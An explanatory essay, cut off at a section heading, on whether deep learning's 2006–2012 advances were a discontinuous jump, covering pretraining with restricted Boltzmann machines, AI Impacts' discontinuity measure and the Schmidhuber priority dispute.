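# Whether the deep learning advances of the late 2000s were a sudden jump in machine learning capability

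## What is the claim, and what would count as a jump?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses deep networks, which are neural networks with several layers of learned units between input and output. Researchers had the basic training method by the mid-1980s, but for the next twenty years they seldom got good results from more than two or three layers, except with one specialised design for images. In 2006 several groups, starting with Geoffrey Hinton's at the University of Toronto, found that a deep network would train well if they first prepared its layers one at a time on unlabelled data. By the end of 2012 deep networks held records in speech and image recognition, and Google and Microsoft were using them. It is still open to dispute whether this was a sudden step in what machines could learn, the start of faster progress, or steady progress that few people had been watching.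 Forecasters care because they use past technologies as evidence of how abruptly AI may advance.

### Networks, weights and test error

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, the input is a list of pixel brightnesses from a small image, and the output is ten scores, one for each digit. Units, or neurons, connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called the weight of that connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple curve. The result becomes an input to units further along. A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the same inputs, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

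According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), extra layers let a network detect more complex patterns in a photograph. Units in the first layer typically respond to edges at particular places and angles, units in the second to small arrangements of edges, and units in the third to combinations that resemble parts of familiar objects. The network learns these detectors during training, without engineers designing them.

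Training begins with random weights and a stock of labelled data, meaning examples paired with the right answer. The program runs a few examples through the network, measures how far the scores are from the correct ones, and works out for each weight whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with new examples. The effect of a weight in the middle of the network is hard to work out, because it reaches the output only through the later layers. Backpropagation handles this with the chain rule of calculus. If x affects y and y affects z, then the effect of x on z is the product of the two effects, or dz/dx = dz/dy × dy/dx. The program starts from the error at the output and works backwards, reusing at each layer what it has just computed for the layer above. Several groups developed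 this idea independently in the 1970s and 1980s.

Unlabelled data are examples without answers, such as photographs that nobody has sorted. They are far cheaper to collect than labelled data. A program can still learn which patterns tend to recur in them, and the methods of 2006 relied on this.

A network with many weights can fit its training examples almost perfectly and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore hold back a separate test set and measure the test error, the share of those unseen examples that the trained program gets wrong. MNIST, a benchmark of 70,000 handwritten digits, keeps 10,000 for testing, so a test error of 1 percent means 100 misread digits. Nearly all the numbers in this dispute are test errors, and a record is the lowest test error published for a given test set by a given date.

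### Why most researchers preferred support vector machines

Neural networks had some early commercial success. Around the mid-1990s, banks adopted a system by Yann LeCun, then at Bell Laboratories, that could read the handwriting on checks. The same approach failed on larger and more complicated images, and interest faded. Timothy B. Lee recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that a Princeton course in the fall of 2008 treated neural networks as a backwater. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher and then a sceptic, later wrote in Communications of the ACM about an inside joke at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that having the words "neural networks" in a paper's title predicted its rejection.

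The favourite of those years was the support vector machine, or SVM. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, describe it as a template matcher with one trained layer on top. The machine stores a selection of training examples x₁, x₂, … xₙ. Given a new image x, it measures the similarity K(x, xᵢ) between that image and each stored one, and then adds up the similarities with a coefficient for each:

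score(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

The sign of the score determines which of two classes the model predicts. The similarity function K is fixed in advance, and training uses labelled data only to set the coefficients a₁ … aₙ and the constant b. The model has no learned intermediate layers.

The main attraction of this arrangement was convexity. The error can be pictured as the height of a landscape, with one position for every possible setting of the adjustable values. For an SVM, the landscape is a single bowl, and any path that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest level. A neural network's landscape is not a bowl. LeCun (2007) showed this with about the smallest network possible in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, a set of slides from a December 2007 talk. The network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so two weights, and it must return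 0.5 for 0.5 and −0.5 for −0.5. Without the curves, the output is w₁ × w₂ × x, so any pair of weights whose product is 1 solves the task perfectly, such as (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Halfway between those two solutions is (0, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input and the error is higher. In a bowl, the error could not rise between two of the lowest points.

With thousands of weights, the landscape might have many hollows where no small change helps, even though much better settings exist elsewhere. Most of the field assumed that training would get stuck in one of them. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that this worry had been largely misplaced, since big networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start. LeCun had said much the same in the 2007 talk, where he diagnosed the NIPS community with an epidemic of "convexivitis". But practical results in 2005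 did little to contradict the majority view. Among methods with no built-in knowledge of images, the talk lists MNIST error rates of 1.60 percent for an ordinary network with one hidden layer, 1.53 for one with two hidden layers and 1.40 for an SVM. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the errors by only seven digits in ten thousand. The SVM also had the better theory behind it, so it was reasonable to prefer it.

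A minority of researchers stayed interested in depth because of an argument about efficiency. Theorems show that a shallow machine can approximate any function as closely as one likes, but Bengio and LeCun pointed out that these theorems don't specify how big the machine has to be. The textbook example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of N binary digits contains an odd number of ones. A tree of two-input gates, about log₂N levels deep, needs N − 1 gates, while a circuit of only two levels needs a number that grows exponentially with N. For 20 digits, the tree needs 19 gates and the two-level circuit needs more than half a million. If recognising a face or a word is at all like parity in this respect, a shallow method will need impossible quantities of hardware and examples.

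People could train one kind of deep network, the convolutional network, long before 2006, which complicates claims about that year. Each unit in a convolutional network takes input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights, so an edge detector learned in one corner works across the whole image. LeCun and colleagues had trained these networks by backpropagation since 1989, and the networks worked well throughout the years when the rest of the field had lost interest.

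### The claim, and three things it could mean

The people who revived deep networks described what happened in 2006 as a breakthrough. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), "The breakthrough to effective training strategies for deep architectures came in 2006." They meant layer-wise pretraining, which trains a network one layer at a time and has little in common with the "pretraining" of today's language models. Bengio was slightly more cautious in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, writing that "something that can be considered a breakthrough" happened that year and that nobody had reported success with deep networks before then, except, according to a footnote, with convolutional networks.

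Six years later, leading researchers were talking about accuracy. *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012), a New York Times article of November 23, 2012, quoted LeCun, by then at New York University, as saying that the "kind of jump we are seeing" in deep-learning systems was "very rare indeed". Richard Rashid, the head of research at Microsoft, called the results of the company's new speech recogniser "the most dramatic change in accuracy" since 1979.

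Erhan and colleagues were talking about a way of training, while LeCun and Rashid were talking about test scores. A new way of training might not improve the best scores for years, and scores might jump for reasons that have little to do with the 2006 method. All of these sources also had a stake in the matter, though that does not make them wrong. "Breakthrough" and "jump" are loose words that fit at least three different patterns in the record.

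One possibility is a step in performance, in which a single advance lifts the best result well above its previous trend and progress then continues at roughly the old pace. Another is a change in the rate of progress, or slope change, in which no one result stands out much but the yearly gains become larger and stay larger. The remaining possibility is a crossover, in which two methods both improve steadily, but the newer one starts far behind, gains faster, and eventually passes the older.

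When a new method overtakes an old one, steady progress can look like a jump. In an invented example, the old method scores 70 percent in year 0 and gains one point a year, while the new method starts at 50 percent and gains four. The new method catches up late in the seventh year, at just under 77 percent. Both methods improve steadily, but the best available score rises by one point a year before the crossover and by four points a year after it. If nobody enters the new method in the main competition until year 10, the winning score goes from 79 percent in year 9 to 90 percent in year 10, an eleven-point rise after nine years of one-point gains. The competition results did jump, but the new method improved by the same four points that year as in every other year.

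Other technologies have clear cases of a step and a slope change, both separately and together. In the land speed record, one of the case studies in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, since extended), no single record was more than ten years ahead of the trend, but the pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. For superconductors, both happened in 1987, when a new compound raised the highest known superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress and the rate of improvement went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace (2020), writing about the same collection, observes that a visible jump is often just the first sign of a more basic change in the growth rate.

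Each pattern requires different evidence. Establishing a step takes a good record of the years before it, while establishing a slope change takes a good record of the years after. A crossover is harder to confirm than either, because it takes results for the new method from the years when it performed worse than the old one. Researchers seldom publish such results, so the early part of the new method's curve is mostly missing. Erhan and colleagues remark in passing that people had often seen poor results from ordinary deep training but rarely reported them.

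### A measure in years

Of the three patterns, the step is the one with a worked-out measure. It comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the rulebook of a project in which that research group combed the history of technology for sudden advances. A discontinuity, in its usage, is an advance that puts some measure well above its past trend, and its size is the number of years by which the advance came early:

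size in years = (new result − previous record) ÷ (past yearly rate) − years elapsed

Say that accuracy on some test has been rising by 2 points a year, and a new system then gains 12 points in a single year. Twelve points are six years' worth of progress, one year has gone by, and the discontinuity is 5 years. In the group's own example a quantity that has been growing by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 over five years. That is 100 years' worth of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. (For error rates, where lower is better, the gain is the fall in error.)

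The subtraction at the end keeps catching up from counting as a jump. If scores on the same test had stayed flat for five years and then risen by 10 points at once, the result would be 10 ÷ 2 − 5 = 0, because they would be no higher than if they had risen steadily by 2 points a year.

Estimating the past rate requires judgement. AI Impacts takes the average rate between the latest point in the record and an earlier one that the researcher picks, and treats the trend as a straight line or an exponential unless it is very clearly something else. This requires at least two earlier results. When progress speeds up, the group adopts the faster rate only after two surprising results in a row. A change in slope will therefore usually register as one or two discontinuities followed by none, and the formula alone cannot distinguish it from a one-time step.

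A discontinuity is "moderate" if it is worth more than ten years of progress and "large" if it is worth more than a hundred. "Substantial" covers both. A discontinuity is "robust" if the earlier trend was so well defined that the new point clearly departs from it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the ratings of chess programs in 2007 as an example of a small discontinuity, worth a bit over five years, and describes jumps of more than about ten years as rare in measures that people care about.

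Ten years is a demanding threshold in a field that already moves fast, and on an error rate it can be impossible to reach. If the best system on a test has a 20 percent error rate, and the record has been falling by 2 points a year, a perfect system the next year would come out at 20 ÷ 2 − 1 = 9 years, which is too few for even a moderate discontinuity. Where progress has been slow, a small gain can pass the threshold. At a past rate of 0.1 points a year, a gain of 1.2 points in one year comes out at 11 years. The formula measures the size of an advance relative to what people had reason to expect, and it is easy to misread as a measure of the advance's value.

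AI Impacts sets aside jumps in measures that start at zero, which it considers common and uninteresting. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which the formula counts as infinitely many years of progress. Part of the claim about 2006 has this form. If nobody could train a deep network before that year and several groups could afterwards, the number of successful deep networks rose from zero, and the formula can't usefully measure the change. The number was not actually zero, however, because researchers had already trained convolutional networks. AI Impacts also argues that an important new ability should come with a jump in some older, broader measure. For deep networks, the obvious candidates are error rates on tests that researchers were already using.

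### Why the same advance can look large or small

Those error rates do not settle the matter on their own, because the gap between two methods can depend heavily on the test. LeCun compared the same two kinds of method, an SVM and a convolutional network, on two sets of stereo images. On the set with uniform settings, the SVM had an error rate of 11.6 percent and the network 5.8 percent, half as high. On the set with objects shifted about amid clutter, the SVM had an error rate of 43.3 percent and the network 7.8 percent, less than a fifth as high.

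Researchers also disagreed about which tests deserved attention. Erhan and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2010, found that deep methods significantly outperformed comparable shallow ones on hard vision and language tasks, and often matched or beat the best results from any method. Malik recalled in Communications of the ACM that the unsupervised techniques of those years had little success on the benchmarks the field cared about, and that computer-vision researchers thought of MNIST as a toy. Both accounts can be true, because the deep learning papers showed a change in the years after 2006 that did not appear on the main vision benchmarks before 2012.

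An advance can look large or small depending on whether it is stated as a gain in accuracy or a reduction in error, even when both figures are correct. Markoff's article describes a Google system that sorted pictures into 20,000 categories with 15.8 percent accuracy, 70 percent better than the best earlier system. That implies the earlier system's accuracy was about 9.3 percent, so the error rate fell from roughly 90.7 to 84.2 percent, a cut of about 7 percent.

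For an error rate there are at least three reasonable scales: the raw percentage, its logarithm and its inverse (one divided by the error). AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* explains the objection to the raw percentage, which is that going from 50 to 49 percent errors should be easier than halving an error rate of 2 percent, although the raw gain is one point in both cases. On a logarithmic scale every halving counts the same. On an inverse scale each halving counts for twice as much as the one before. Take a test on which the record error is 40 percent one year, 36 the next and 18 the year after:

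| Scale | Gain in the second year | Gain in the third year | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 4 points | 18 points | 3.5 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0.152 | 1.000 | 5.6 years |
| Inverse | 0.0028 | 0.0278 | 9 years |

Three published numbers thus give estimates from three and a half to nine years. AI Impacts' estimates for the real image recognition result of 2012 have a similar spread, from three to six years.

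The table also estimates the past rate of progress from a single year-to-year difference, so a small change in one result can alter the estimate a lot. If the first year's winner had been slightly luckier and made 38 percent errors instead of 40, the past rate on the raw scale would have been 2 points a year, and the same new system would have been a discontinuity of 8 years instead of 3.5. A longer record helps, but one must still judge what kind of growth to expect. In figures for the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876, AI Impacts counts eleven discontinuities of ten years or more if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth, which steepens faster than any exponential.

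The last choice is the baseline, meaning the earlier result that the new one has to beat. On MNIST, the answer depends largely on this choice. In LeCun's table, the pretrained network associated with Hinton's 2006 work has a test error of 0.95 percent, compared with 1.40 percent for the SVM. That is a substantial improvement, with about a third fewer errors. But both figures belong to a category of methods that have no built-in knowledge of images and treat a picture as a list of numbers in no particular order. Outside that category, an SVM with extra training examples, made by shifting and slanting the digits, had already reached 0.80 percent. A convolutional network trained on bent and stretched digits had reached 0.40 percent in 2003. The 2006 network therefore did not set a record for MNIST as a whole, because it was worse than a result from three years earlier.

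LeCun's own group pretrained part of a convolutional network, added distorted digits to the training set, and got a test error of 0.39 percent. An otherwise similar network that started from random weights had an error of 0.49 percent, so pretraining prevented ten errors per ten thousand digits. That difference is the better guide to what pretraining does for a network. The comparison with the 2003 record bears on whether machine learning as a whole had jumped, and the pretrained network beat that record by one digit in ten thousand.

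## How does layer-wise pretraining work?

In the deep networks of the 1990s, backpropagation often made only tiny corrections to the layers furthest from the output. Layer-wise pretraining avoids this problem by giving each layer its own learning task, based only on the output of the layer below. The error signal passes through the whole network only later, when the weights are already reasonable.

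### Vanishing gradients

Before 2006, units usually passed their weighted sums through the sigmoid curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope, σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), peaks at 0.25 when the output is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when the output reaches 0.9.

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope, and by a weight, each time the signal passes back through a layer. Take a simple chain with one unit per layer and every weight equal to 1:

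| Sigmoid layers crossed | Signal left, at most | Signal left if every output is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.00073 |
| 5 | 0.00098 | 0.0000059 |

After five layers, less than a thousandth of the signal is left. In a real network, the signal returns along many paths whose contributions partly add up, so the loss is usually less severe than in the chain. Larger weights also help, since a weight of 4 cancels a slope of 0.25, but they tend to push units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. If the factors are above 1, the signal grows at every layer and training becomes unstable. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, showed in his 1991 diploma thesis that error signals in typical deep networks shrink or grow exponentially with the number of layers.

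Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, tested pretraining on an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. The inputs were 784-pixel images of curves, each drawn from three random points, so six numbers were enough to describe any of them. The encoding half of the network had layers of 400, 200, 100, 50, 25 and 6 units, and the decoding half mirrored it. Starting from small random weights, the network produced the average of the training images whatever the input, even after prolonged training. After pretraining, the same network improved rapidly. A shallower autoencoder, with a single layer of 532 units between the pixels and the six-number code, could learn without pretraining, but more slowly.

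In the conference tutorial *Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton (2007) also criticized backpropagation for needing labelled data. The label on a handwritten digit picks out one of ten classes, so it supplies at most log₂10, or about 3.3, bits of information. The image contains far more. Hinton proposed to keep adjusting the weights in small steps, but to learn a model of the images, p(image), before learning p(label | image).

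### Restricted Boltzmann machines

Hinton's group used a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) for each layer, a model Paul Smolensky had introduced in 1986 under the name "harmonium". An RBM has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, which come to detect features. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, with the same weight in both directions. Units within a layer are not connected. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), depending partly on chance.

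Every joint state of the machine has an energy:

E(v, h) = − Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Here vᵢ and hⱼ are the states of visible unit i and hidden unit j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The biases bᵢ and cⱼ are constants that make a unit more or less inclined to be on. A positive weight lowers the energy when both of its units are on. States with low energy are the probable ones:

p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) ÷ Z

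Z is the sum of e^(−E) over every joint state, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For 784 pixels and 500 hidden units there are 2¹²⁸⁴ joint states, a number with 387 digits, so no computer can add up the terms one by one.

The missing connections within each layer make the machine usable all the same. Once the visible states are fixed, the hidden units are independent of one another, and the reverse holds too:

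p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

p(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼwᵢⱼ)

A program can therefore update a whole layer in one step.

Training should make the real images more probable. For a single weight, the direction that does so is

∂ log p(v) / ∂wᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model

The angle brackets denote averages. The first term is how often units i and j are on together when the visible units hold a training image, and the second is how often they are on together when the machine runs freely. The first is easy to measure, but measuring the second requires repeatedly updating the two layers in turn until the starting image no longer matters, which is slow and gives noisy results.

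Contrastive divergence, which Hinton published in 2002, is the shortcut that made RBMs practical. The program starts from a training image, samples the hidden units, uses them to produce a reconstruction of the image, samples the hidden units once more, and stops there. The change in each weight is

Δwᵢⱼ = ε × (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step.

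### One update by hand

Take a machine with three visible and two hidden units, all biases fixed at zero, and ε = 0.1. The weights from the visible units to h₁ are 1, 1 and 0, and those to h₂ are −1, 0 and 1. The training image is v = (1, 1, 0).

The input to h₁ is 1 + 1 = 2, so it turns on with probability σ(2) = 0.88. The input to h₂ is −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. Suppose the random draws give h = (1, 0). In the downward pass, the three visible units turn on with probabilities 0.73, 0.73 and 0.50. Suppose the draws give the reconstruction (1, 0, 1). The two hidden units then turn on with probabilities 0.73 and 0.50. Suppose both turn on.

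| Connection | Both on with the image? | Both on with the reconstruction? | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ to h₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v₁ to h₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| v₂ to h₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| v₂ to h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₃ to h₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| v₃ to h₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Five units have only 32 joint states, so we can compute Z here and check the result. The probability of the training image rises from 15.6 to 17.4 percent, and that of the faulty reconstruction falls from 10.1 to 9.0 percent. Other random draws could have produced a worse step, which is one reason real training averages the changes over a batch of perhaps a hundred images.

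The calculation uses no labels, and each weight changes according to the two units it connects. After many thousands of steps, the hidden units respond to recurring parts of the images. In one of Hinton's demonstrations, an RBM with 50 hidden units learned only from images of the digit 2. It reconstructed new 2s well, but its reconstruction of a different digit looked like a 2.

### Stacking the machines

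A single layer of features is a limited model of an image. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) built a deeper model by training an RBM on the output of another RBM. The network for MNIST had 784 input pixels, followed by hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, and about 1.7 million weights.

"A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets" (2006) first trained a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) between the pixels and the first 500 hidden units, making 30 passes through 44,000 images. The paper then froze the RBM's weights and ran every image through it, which turned each image into 500 numbers, the probabilities that the hidden units would be on. A second RBM took those numbers as its input in place of pixels and learned features built from the first RBM's features. The third RBM, with 2,000 hidden units, took the second's output as its data,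 together with ten extra visible units that held the label, so labels entered only at the last stage of pretraining. Each layer took a few hours to train on a 3 GHz processor.

The finished stack is a deep belief network. Its top two layers still form an RBM, with connections that work in both directions, while the connections below them lead downward, from features to pixels. To draw a 4, the network keeps the label unit for 4 on while the top two layers update each other many times, then passes the result down to the pixels once. To read a digit, it passes the image up, tries each of the ten labels, and picks the one that gives the top RBM the lowest free energy (a version of the energy that accounts for all possible states of its hidden units).

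Training one layer at a time leaves a flaw because the lower weights are fixed before the upper layers exist. Hinton and colleagues corrected this in a fine-tuning stage, using what they called the up-down algorithm. They first separated the weights that carry signals up from those that carry signals down, which had been identical until then. On the up-pass, the program sets the states of the hidden units from the image upward and adjusts the downward weights so that each layer better reproduces the one below. It then runs a few rounds of contrastive divergence on the top RBM. On the down-pass, it generates states from the top downward and adjusts the upward weights so that they better recover each layer's states from the layer below.

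This stage was much slower than the pretraining. It took more than 350 passes through the data and brought the total training time to about a week, but it halved the number of misread test digits. The "fast" in the paper's title applies only to the layer-by-layer pretraining. The best-known result of 2006 involved no backpropagation, although later work nearly always combined it with pretraining.

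### Complementary priors and the guarantee

Hinton and colleagues arrived at stacking RBMs from a problem with networks that generate data from the top down, which they call "explaining away". In their example, a house jumps, which either an earthquake or a truck hitting the house could cause. Both causes are rare and independent of each other. Once we know the house jumped, they are no longer independent, because evidence of an earthquake makes the truck unnecessary to explain the jump. With the weights in their example, the probability is 0.4999 that only the truck caused it, 0.4999 that only the earthquake did, and 0.0001 that both did.

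To train such a network, a program has to infer which hidden causes probably produced each image. If 500 hidden causes are competing explanations for the same pixels, the program can't infer each one separately and would have to consider 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. The answer also depends on the prior, which is the probability of each combination before the image is taken into account. The prior in turn depends on all the layers above, which are still untrained.

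A suitable prior can cancel this competition. If the layers above make the two causes tend to occur together as strongly as the evidence makes them tend to exclude each other, the two effects cancel and the causes are independent again. Hinton and colleagues call this a complementary prior. They found one in an infinitely deep network in which every layer uses the same weights, alternating between a weight matrix and its transpose. Generating an image from this network, from the infinitely distant top down to the pixels, takes the same steps as updating an RBM's two layers in turn forever, so the infinite network and the RBM are the same model.

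The equivalence also shows what contrastive divergence leaves out. In the infinite network, the exact gradient for a shared weight is a sum with contributions from every layer. With superscripts for the layers, counting upward from the data, it reads

⟨hⱼ⁰(vᵢ⁰ − vᵢ¹)⟩ + ⟨vᵢ¹(hⱼ⁰ − hⱼ¹)⟩ + ⟨hⱼ¹(vᵢ¹ − vᵢ²)⟩ + …

Multiplying out the first two terms cancels the products of vᵢ¹ and hⱼ⁰ and leaves ⟨vᵢ⁰hⱼ⁰⟩ − ⟨vᵢ¹hⱼ¹⟩, which is the contrastive divergence rule. The method drops the third and all later terms.

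Seen this way, training the first RBM means training the bottom layer of a deep network on the assumption that all the higher layers share its weights. Training the second RBM means dropping that assumption for the bottom layer and letting the layers above it learn weights of their own. An RBM defines the probability of an image as

p(v) = Σₕ p(h) p(v | h)

where p(h) says how often each combination of features occurs and p(v | h) says what image it produces. The second RBM keeps p(v | h) as it is and replaces p(h) with a better model of the features that real images give rise to.

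The guarantee rests on a lower bound for the log probability of an image:

log p(v) ≥ Σₕ Q(h | v) [log p(h) + log p(v | h)] − Σₕ Q(h | v) log Q(h | v)

Q(h | v) is the program's estimate of which hidden states produced the image, and the two sides are equal only when this estimate is exactly right. It is exactly right in the infinite network with shared weights, so the bound equals the true value when the first layer is frozen. After that, Q and p(v | h) stay fixed and only log p(h) changes. Any improvement to the model of the features therefore raises the bound, and the true value cannot be lower than the bound.

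Suppose the log probability and its lower bound are both −100 after the first layer. Training the second layer raises the bound to −95 and the log probability to perhaps −92. Because there is now a gap between them, a third layer might raise the bound to −94 while the log probability falls to −93. So a second layer cannot make the model worse than it was with one, but for later layers the guarantee applies only to the bound.

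The proof also assumes that each RBM learns by following the exact gradient, and that all layers are the same size, so that a new layer can start with a copy of the weights below it. In practice, Hinton and colleagues used contrastive divergence, which drops most of the terms of the gradient. A step can therefore lower the probability of the data, and they acknowledged that using the method "voids the guarantee". The layers of their MNIST network also differed in size. Even if the guarantee had held, it would have applied to the probability of the images, not the number of digits misread, so the case that layer-wise pretraining builds better classifiers depended on experiments.

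### Autoencoders

Hinton and Salakhutdinov used the same pretraining to build an autoencoder. They trained a stack of RBMs, each narrower than the last, and then "unrolled" it. The stack's weights formed the encoder, and the same weights, transposed and in reverse order, formed the decoder. They then replaced the random on-off states with continuous values and fine-tuned the entire network by backpropagation. For MNIST the layers had 1,000, 500, 250 and 30 units, so 30 numbers represented the 784 pixels of each image. The average squared error of the reconstructions was 3.0 per image, compared with 13.9 for principal components analysis, the standard linear method of compressing data, using the same 30 numbers. The method worked even though the guarantee does not cover layers that get narrower.

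They also described the method that most later work followed. To turn a pretrained stack into a classifier, they added ten output units on top and trained the whole network on labeled data by backpropagation, in small steps to avoid disturbing what the layers had already learned. They had tried various pretraining settings and saw no significant difference in the final results, so they concluded that the exact pretrained weights do not matter as long as they lie in a good starting region.

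If that is right, the RBM may not matter much either. In a 2007 paper, Bengio's group in Montreal replaced each RBM with an autoencoder with one hidden layer. They trained the first autoencoder to reproduce the pixels, discarded its decoding half, and trained the next one to reproduce the hidden values of the first. This method requires no random sampling, and each autoencoder is shallow enough to train with plain backpropagation. After fine-tuning with labels, the stacked autoencoders did about as well on MNIST as a deep belief network.

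The Montreal group tried two further changes. In one, they trained each layer with labels, as the hidden layer of a small temporary classifier. This gave worse results, and they suspected that such a layer discards information that later layers could have used. In the other, they trained all the layers at the same time, with each still modelling only the output of the layer below. This worked at least as well as training them one after another, so the benefit seems to have come from giving each layer a separate task that needed no labels, rather than from the order of training.

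An autoencoder whose hidden layer is wider than its input can succeed by merely copying. At New York University, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (2006), used a wide hidden layer but forced its output to be sparse, so that only a few hidden units are active for any one image. The function that enforces this is nearly flat almost everywhere, which brings back the vanishing gradient within a single layer. They got round it by splitting each update in two. For a given image patch X, the program first searches for the code Z that minimises

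½‖Z − W_C X‖² + ½‖X − W_D Z̄‖²

where W_C holds the encoder's weights, W_D the decoder's, and Z̄ is the sparse version of Z. The first part measures how far the code is from what the encoder predicts, and the second how badly the decoder reconstructs the patch. With the code fixed, the program then adjusts both sets of weights. On handwritten digits, the learned features looked like pen strokes.

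LeCun's group used this method to reach a 0.39 percent error rate on MNIST, with less pretraining than later summaries suggest. Hinton's tutorial lists the result under "layer-by-layer pre-training", but Ranzato and colleagues pretrained only the first layer of their convolutional network, on 5 by 5 pixel patches. They mentioned stacking several such modules as a possible extension.

### A precursor from 1991

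Fifteen years earlier, Jürgen Schmidhuber had trained a stack of networks one level at a time, without labels, for much the same reason. He used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and feed their internal state back in at each step. An error signal that travels back over 100 time steps passes through the equivalent of 100 layers, so the gradient vanishes in the same way.

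Schmidhuber's 1991 conference paper *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions* trains a recurrent network to predict its next input. When the predictions stop improving, the program freezes the network's weights and adds a second network on top. The second network receives only the inputs that the first failed to predict, each with a record of when it occurred. No information is lost, because the first network can reconstruct the inputs it predicted correctly. When the second network stops improving, the program adds a third, and so on.

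So each level works with a shorter sequence than the level below it. Suppose only every fiftieth letter in a 1,000-letter string is a surprise, and the last surprise depends on one 500 letters earlier. These two letters are 500 steps apart for the first network but only 10 for the second, which is close enough for an error signal to pass between them.

Schmidhuber also described a version with two networks, in which the lower one must predict the upper one's internal state as well as its own next input, and so gradually learns what the upper one has learned. On a task where relevant events were 20 steps apart, conventional recurrent networks had made no progress after more than a million training sequences, while most runs of the two-network system needed fewer than 5,000. Hochreiter, whose thesis that year analysed the vanishing gradient, carried out the experiments. They showed that the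 method could solve a problem conventional training could not, but because they all used short artificial sequences, they did not show how well it would work on speech or images.

Schmidhuber has argued for years that this work anticipated the methods of 2006. When LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published their 2015 review of deep learning in Nature, he replied with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He objected that they pointed to their own pretraining work without making clear that it was "very similar in spirit and justification" to his. The methods are indeed similar. Both train a stack from the bottom up without labels, freeze each level before adding the next, and give the new level a re-description of the data as input. They also have matching theoretical results, since adding a network to the 1991 stack improves a bound on how briefly the data can be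 described, and a shorter description corresponds to a higher probability.

The 1991 and 2006 methods also differ substantially. The 1991 stack passes on the inputs it failed to predict, whereas an RBM passes on features of the whole image, and the 1991 method depends on sequences in which much of the input is predictable. In the version with many levels, the lower networks stay frozen, so it lacks the fine-tuning of all layers together that halved the 2006 network's errors. Schmidhuber was also not the first to stack networks in this way. Dana Ballard had proposed a hierarchy of autoencoders in 1987, each trained on the codes of the one below, though the task Ballard tested it on did not really need a deep network.

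The argument over credit has since widened to other inventions. In 2020 Schmidhuber attacked the citation for Hinton's Honda Prize. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quoted Hinton's reply on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," which did not address pretraining. The dispute resumed when Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point* (Wadhwa, 2024) names Schmidhuber among the critics. By 2026, according to akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*, Schmidhuber was claiming 1991 precedents for pretraining, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and distillation (training one network to imitate another).

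The earlier date matters more to the question of a sudden jump than who deserves the credit. Bengio stated that nobody had reported success with deep networks before 2006, except with convolutional ones, but this is true only if recurrent networks are also left out. The central idea of layer-wise pretraining was in print by 1991 and did not attract a surge of interest, so the idea alone cannot explain the timing of what happened after 2006.

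Schmidhuber's group had meanwhile found a way to avoid pretraining. In 1997 he and Hochreiter published long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with special units that let an error signal pass back over many steps without shrinking. LSTM starts from random weights, and Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) notes that it could learn tasks that the 1991 system could not.

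## How much better were the first results, from 2006 to 2009?

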